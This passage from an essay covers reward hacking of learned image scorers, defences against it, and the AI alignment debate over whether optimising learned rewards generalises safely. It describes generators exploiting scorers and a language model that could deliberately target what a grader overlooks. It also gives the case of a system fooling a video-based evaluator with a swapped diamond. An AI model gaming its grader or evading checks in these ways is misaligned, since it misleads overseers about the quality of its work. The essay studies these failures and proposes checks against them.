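| Starting network | ImageReward test | PickScore test | HPSv2 test | HPSv3 test |
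|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.4% | 63.9% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | 57.9% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter network was the most accurate on every test, but the 2-billion-parameter network did worse than CLIP on three of the four. Switching to a vision-language model therefore isn't enough to improve accuracy. Wider data didn't help CLIP much either. The older HPSv2, which also starts from CLIP, got 65.3% on the HPSv3 test without HPSv3's training data. The new CLIP version may have done worse than it could have because its training settings were chosen for the larger network.

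Giving each score a spread made a smaller difference in HPSv3. Training averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible scores of both pictures, so a wide spread moves the prediction towards 50%. Adding the spread raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% on the PickScore test, but only from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPSv3's own test. A developer might use a wide spread as a warning not to trust a reward, but training doesn't ensure that the spread widens for unfamiliar pictures.

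Ma and colleagues compared scorers as rewards by using each one to select pictures. They first used the scorer to pick the best of four generators for a prompt. That generator made a batch of pictures, and the highest-scoring one, with noise added, became the starting point for the next batch. After four such rounds, they kept the highest-scoring picture.

In a study of 100 pairs, people preferred HPSv3's selections to ImageReward's 87% of the time, and clearly preferred them to PickScore's and HPSv2's. PickScore's selections tended to be over-saturated and contain things that didn't fit the prompt. HPSv3 therefore seems a better guide for this kind of search, though part of its advantage may come from choosing a better generator at the start.

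Repeated selection is still much weaker than training, so the comparison doesn't show how HPSv3 holds up under thousands of weight updates. When used alone, Arena's preference model led a generator to drop prompt details, even though it is larger and learned from more votes.

### Matching defences to failures

Most of these defences reduce a scorer's sensitivity to changes people can't see. Few deal with visible habits such as strong colour.

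| Defence | Invisible changes | Visible habits |
|---|---|---|
| Purification | Helps if the generator hasn't trained against it | Leaves colour, gloss and attractive faces largely intact |
| Smoothing over noise | Limits the gain from small changes | No direct effect |
| Adversarial training | Helps within the training budget | No direct effect beyond that budget |
| RSA-FT | Designed for these, though its tests don't measure them separately | Little effect in theory when a bias is smooth |
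| Retraining against references | Helps with patterns the references lack | Helps if the references don't share the habit |
| Larger network and wider data | Not tested directly | Reduces some habits |

Separate scorers for known flaws also address visible damage. Examples are ArtifactReward, from Hong and colleagues, and the writing and style detectors in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Some damage, such as a shift toward a photographic look, is visible only when compared with the base model's output, since a photographic-looking picture may be excellent in itself.

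A developer who trains on a preference model's gradient probably needs protection against both kinds of failure. RSA-FT changes how the generator uses the gradient, while retraining the scorer changes what it rewards, so the two could in principle be combined.

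## What image scorers show about learned rewards in general

Developers also train models to grade written answers, computer code and plans, and use the grades as rewards in much the same way. AI safety researchers disagree about whether image generators are an encouraging example for these systems, and much of the disagreement began with an argument about faces.

### Faces without noses

Early writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, feared that human values were fragile, meaning that a description of them that left out one thing might lead to disaster. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the example of a powerful AI that values conscious experience but has no equivalent of boredom. It might fill the universe with copies of whichever experience it rated highest.

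Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists what she sees as holes in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. One is that faces seem fragile in the way human values are said to be, yet machines learn faces well. A face without a nose looks wrong, and a programmer who tried to write down every rule for drawing faces would probably forget something. Generators that learn from photographs still include the nose. If a network can learn something as complicated as a face from examples, it may be able to learn human values without leaving out anything essential.

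Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, replied on Twitter that he would be impressed when the "maximally-facelike image" looked human. He accepted that narrow systems that don't optimise anything can exist, but thought they wouldn't matter. A face generator only has to produce faces like those it learned from. An AI that acts on learned values would search for the outcome with the highest value, so its values would also have to be right about outcomes unlike anything in its training data.

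Suppose h(x) is the true preference for a picture x, and a learned scorer f gives its scores on the same scale. A developer usually tests f by its average error on ordinary pictures:

E[ |f(x) − h(x)| ]

What matters to someone who wants the best possible picture is how much they lose by trusting f:

h(x_h) − h(x_f)

Here x_h is the picture with the highest true preference and x_f is the picture with the highest score. A small average error on the test does not limit this loss, because the test may not include x_f. The same formula can compare two sets of values, with possible futures in place of pictures.

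The evidence on classifiers mostly supports Soares. Nguyen and colleagues generated images that classifiers labelled with high confidence, and most were unrecognisable. But Santurkar and colleagues used a robust classifier and showed that a high-scoring image can look right. Neither experiment found the highest-scoring image possible.

### The most probable face

Other participants answered that Soares had maximised the wrong quantity. A face generator such as StyleGAN2-ADA turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and each number is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Setting them all to zero is therefore the most probable input, and it produces an ordinary face. In their view, the strange images come from maximising a classifier's output, which nobody does to generate a face.

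The all-zero input is weaker evidence than it seems, because the most probable input doesn't necessarily produce the most probable picture. Probability also isn't a measure of quality. The most probable essay under a language model may be a single word or, after a correction for length, one word repeated throughout. Getting an excellent essay requires a reliable way to recognise excellence, even in essays unlike any in the model's training data.

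Grace's example faces came from a GAN, which also trains a generator against a learned judge, the discriminator. This works because the discriminator keeps learning along with the generator. If a developer froze the discriminator and kept training the generator, the generator would eventually learn to exploit some defect in the discriminator.

Defenders of the comparison suggest that an AI developer could keep retraining the evaluator as the system improved, instead of freezing it. That is a fair answer, but labeling new plans as good or bad takes more work than labeling images for a GAN, where every photograph automatically counts as real and every generated picture as fake.

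### Is a planner a sampler or a maximiser?

The next disagreement was about what a capable AI would do with its evaluator. Grace's defenders pointed out that a diffusion model draws a sample from the pictures that fit the prompt rather than looking for the highest-scoring one. A planner could likewise draw a plan from those likely to achieve a goal.

On this view, more computing power wouldn't turn good plans into grotesque ones. A better generator would produce more realistic plans, and a better evaluator would steer them more accurately towards the goal. If the evaluator were too weak, the output would be realistic but miss the goal, like a realistic picture of a corpse in response to a request for a happy child. An unrealistic plan would fail when somebody tried it.

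Bayes' rule shows how much protection sampling gives. If p₀(x) is the probability that the planner would draw plan x anyway, and P(good | x) is the evaluator's probability that the plan is good, then sampling from the "good" plans gives

p(x | good) = p₀(x)·P(good | x) / P(good)

Conditioning on the evaluator rating a plan good makes any plan at most 1/P(good) times as likely as before, because no probability exceeds 1. If the evaluator accepts a tenth of the planner's plans on average, a harmful plan that fools it completely becomes at most ten times as likely. Choosing the best of 10 plans has the same limit.

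The protection weakens when the developer gives the evaluator more influence, for example by replacing P(good | x) with P(good | x)^w, much as classifier guidance does. Suppose 10% of plans are good, and the evaluator gives each of them a probability of 0.9. Nearly all the rest are useless and get 0.1, but one plan in a million is harmful and gets a probability of 1. At w = 1, half of the planner's output is good. At w = 10, nearly all of it is good, and about 29 plans in a million are harmful. Harmful plans make up 27% of the output at w = 100 and over 99.9% at w = 200.

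Critics of the sampling view also argued that sampling is safe because it stays close to what is typical. That works for faces, but a planner that sticks to ordinary human plans can't do much better than people. The critics predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would struggle to draw good faces, even with a classifier to guide it. Many good futures may be just as unlike anything in a planner's training data.

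Defenders replied that a planner needn't copy human plans. It can also learn from its own simulated attempts, using a world model, which predicts the result of each action. But this lets the planner move further from the plans people have judged, and errors in the world model can also make bad plans look good.

A quantiliser ranks the actions a person might take and picks at random from, say, the top 1%, so it is at most 100 times as likely as the person to take any given action. But this limit doesn't help if a dangerous action is already fairly likely. For example, people might well consider building a powerful maximiser, and that plan could rank highly.

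Some participants thought very capable planners would rely on tree search, which explores many sequences of actions and follows the most promising ones. Game-playing programs use it to find rare but excellent moves. It optimises much harder than sampling, so it is also more likely to find errors in the world model. Others doubted that tree search would scale to general planning.

### What tuned generators add

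A generator trained on a score lies somewhere between a sampler and a maximiser, the two extremes that the sides of the debate were describing. With a KL penalty of strength b, its ideal output distribution is proportional to p₀(x)·e^(r(x)/b). This approaches the base model as b grows and keeps only the highest-scoring outputs as b approaches zero. Sampling from the good plans is the special case where r(x) = log P(good | x) and b = 1, and guidance of strength w corresponds to b = 1/w.

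Moderate optimisation of a learned reward often helps, as ReNO's noise search and Flow-GRPO's training with a KL penalty showed. Without the penalty, Flow-GRPO reached the same benchmark score, but image quality fell much more.

These results suggest that hard optimisation can make a diffusion model unsafe when a developer trains it on a score as well as on photographs, as the run that rewarded large JPEG files showed. The claim that diffusion models are safe however hard one optimises them still holds when the developer only trains a larger model on more photographs.

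But tuned generators tended to produce glossy, over-coloured or repetitive pictures that still looked like pictures, rather than the monsters that Soares's reply suggests. The pictures of turtles with a misspelled number written above them are closer to the corpse example, because they showed the wrong thing plausibly enough to get a high reward. A developer who expects reward hacking to look bizarre could miss both kinds of failure.

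The scorer's error on the pictures an optimiser finds depends on how freely the optimiser can search, as well as how long it runs. Best-of-n selection makes any picture at most n times as likely, so the scorer's average error on the selected pictures is at most n times its average error on ordinary ones. If the ordinary error averages 0.01 and n is 64, the error after selection can't average more than 0.64. Although this limit is loose, an unrestricted search doesn't have one.

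Researchers have also used image experiments to test improving the evaluator alongside the generator. Mao and colleagues retrained PickScore, which helped, but some of the scorer's bias remained, and the retraining needed reference pictures from a stronger generator. A developer who wants plans better than any that exist has no equivalent references.

### Turner's case against optimising for grades

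Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects to a common design in which one part of a system, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, evaluates them. Suppose the developer wants an AI to make diamonds. The usual approach divides the work in two:

- The developer finds a grader that accurately predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce.
- The developer trains the actor to propose plans that the grader rates highly.

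Turner argues that even if the training succeeds, the actor has the wrong goal. It pursues high grades, with diamonds only a means to them. If some misleading plan would get a higher grade than any honest one, the actor has a reason to look for it. The problem gets worse as the actor becomes more intelligent, because it gets better at finding such plans. To prevent this, the grader would have to be right about every plan the actor could think of.

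Turner would rather have an AI that values diamonds directly. People don't usually search for whatever situation would most strongly trigger their own desires. Someone who likes sweets buys some on the way home, and that liking can lead to a sensible choice without being reliable in every imaginable situation. In his account, values guide the search for plans and are not its target. An agent that can think about its own reasoning would also avoid situations likely to distort its values, as a person might avoid an addictive drug.

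Turner's critics replied that the danger remains in another form, because a strong search goes wrong if it aims at the wrong target, whether the target is a grade or a value. An agent might trick a grader, but training an agent to hold values directly might produce values slightly different from those the developer intended. Turner would have to show that the second problem is smaller, and noticing a slightly wrong value may itself require a good evaluator.

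They were also unconvinced that a realistic agent thinks of only two or three plans and then chooses among them. If the agent's learned values shaped those plans, errors in the values shaped them too. If nothing selected the plans strongly, the agent probably isn't very capable.

Turner's side has a partial answer: an agent's ideas and values develop together. An animal welfare activist and a business owner think of different plans, rather than grading the same plans differently, because they have spent years learning about different things. An agent that cares about diamonds should therefore mostly think of ways to make diamonds. A slightly wrong love of diamonds may also be closer to the developer's goal than a love of high grades.

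Another objection is that a learned reward may be the only guide available when there is no human behaviour to copy and no game that the system can play against itself to learn who wins.

Image generators illustrate parts of both positions. A search such as ReNO does what Turner warns about, since each time it makes a picture, it looks for noise that gets a high score. A generator trained with reinforcement learning no longer consults the scorer once training ends, and nothing suggests that it pursues a high score. It still draws over-saturated pictures if training rewarded them, so a flawed grader can do harm during training even if an AI doesn't pursue grades.

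This means that avoiding grade-seeking agents isn't enough, because the developer also has to worry about what a model has learned from the grades. It doesn't refute Turner, whose argument is mainly about what a capable agent ends up pursuing.

### Where the comparison breaks down

People can usually see that a picture is spoiled within a second or two, but a flawed plan may look excellent until somebody carries it out, and a false proof may survive hours of reading. In a standard example of a failure that people can't see, a system guards a diamond and a person grades it from video. If a thief swaps the diamond for a copy, the video looks the same as before, so the person gives the system full marks. Watching more carefully doesn't help, because the video doesn't show whether the diamond is real.

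Image generation is a relatively easy case for controlling reward hacking because people can see most of the results, although their judgement of pictures has its own biases, such as a preference for attractive faces. If reward hacking occurs even here, it should be harder to control where people can't see most of the results.

Over-optimisation also happens with text. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* found that when language models graded school mathematics, the reward rose while fewer answers were correct. The researchers could detect this because the problems had known answers. A developer who used the same graders for business advice would have seen only the rising reward.

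People can also judge pictures quickly. At ten seconds each, the 2,500 votes needed to tell a 52% win rate from an even split take about seven hours. If each judgement required an expert to study a plan for a day, 2,500 judgements would take one person about ten working years.

Mistakes also matter less with pictures. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes low-stakes problems, where no single error does much harm, from high-stakes ones, where one could be disastrous. If a generator spoils one picture in a million, somebody deletes the picture and the developer adds it to the training data. But if one plan in a million is disastrous and always gets the highest score, a system that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans will choose a disastrous one in about 0.1% of decisions. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

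An image generator also doesn't model its evaluator. It finds exploits by chance or by following the scorer's gradient, so when it is trained on scores without the gradient, it may never find very rare ones. A language model has been trained on text about tests, marking schemes and the habits of graders. It could in principle work out what a grader will overlook and deliberately aim for that, in which case an exploit's rarity would offer less protection. The turtle pictures show that a generator can fool an evaluator without this ability, but having it could make the search for exploits much faster.

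These differences suggest that image results understate the problem for advanced planners. Other differences suggest the opposite. Many attacks on image scorers add up tiny changes to thousands of pixels, but text can't be changed in such small steps because it consists of separate words. That may be one reason why Kwa and colleagues' search for text that would exploit a real scorer found nothing of much use. Developers can also check code by running it, and formal proofs by passing them to a program that verifies every step, whereas pictures don't allow such checks.

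Researchers have disagreed for years about how far better training can close the gap. In 2018, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected networks to keep strange errors that a powerful intelligence could find, no matter how much computing power went into training. Christiano thought a large enough network with enough data could probably become robust through adversarial training.

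The essay cautiously favours Christiano's view, because changes that fool the best adversarially trained image classifiers also tend to alter what people see. A reader's comment on the essay points to a difficulty in applying this to values. Adversarial training needs a list of the changes an attacker may make and a correct label for each result. Nobody can write such a list for every action of a superhuman planner, and the people who supply the labels may also have blind spots that an optimiser could find.

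### Limits and checks

A developer who uses a learned reward should set a limit on optimisation before the run begins, because the reward can't be used to decide when to stop. The limit can be the number of candidates for selection, or a KL divergence from the original base model for training. It has to cover the whole process, since methods that reset the reference model or select repeatedly can move far from that original model in small steps.

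People should also judge new outputs from each version of the model, because old ratings apply to an older version's outputs. If the developer trains the scorer on the new ratings, they should collect fresh ones for the next check. Otherwise the model may learn to satisfy the check without improving.

Inspecting the highest-scoring outputs can reveal exploits that a random sample would probably miss. Suppose a model produces 100,000 answers, and the 100 with the highest scores are all exploits. A random sample of 100 answers has only about a 10% chance of including even one of them, while inspecting the 100 highest-scoring answers finds them all. A random sample is still necessary for estimating overall quality and for catching exploits that have become common.

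Human checks can't establish that a failure is extremely rare. If people inspect N random outputs and find no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. Three hundred clean outputs are therefore consistent with a failure rate of 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean outputs, even if the people checking them never made a mistake.

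When people can't reliably judge the output, the developer can mix in tasks with known answers and keep those answers out of the reward and the training data. If accuracy on these tasks falls while the reward rises, training should stop. This works best if the model can't tell the test tasks from the others. Accuracy on the test tasks is weak evidence of how the model does on much harder ones.

Even a good average isn't enough for actions that nobody can undo. The developer can have the system propose such actions instead of taking them on its own, and allow time for people to test the plan on a small scale. A trial can reveal problems that the learned reward doesn't reflect and that a person reading the plan wouldn't notice, but not problems that appear only at full scale.
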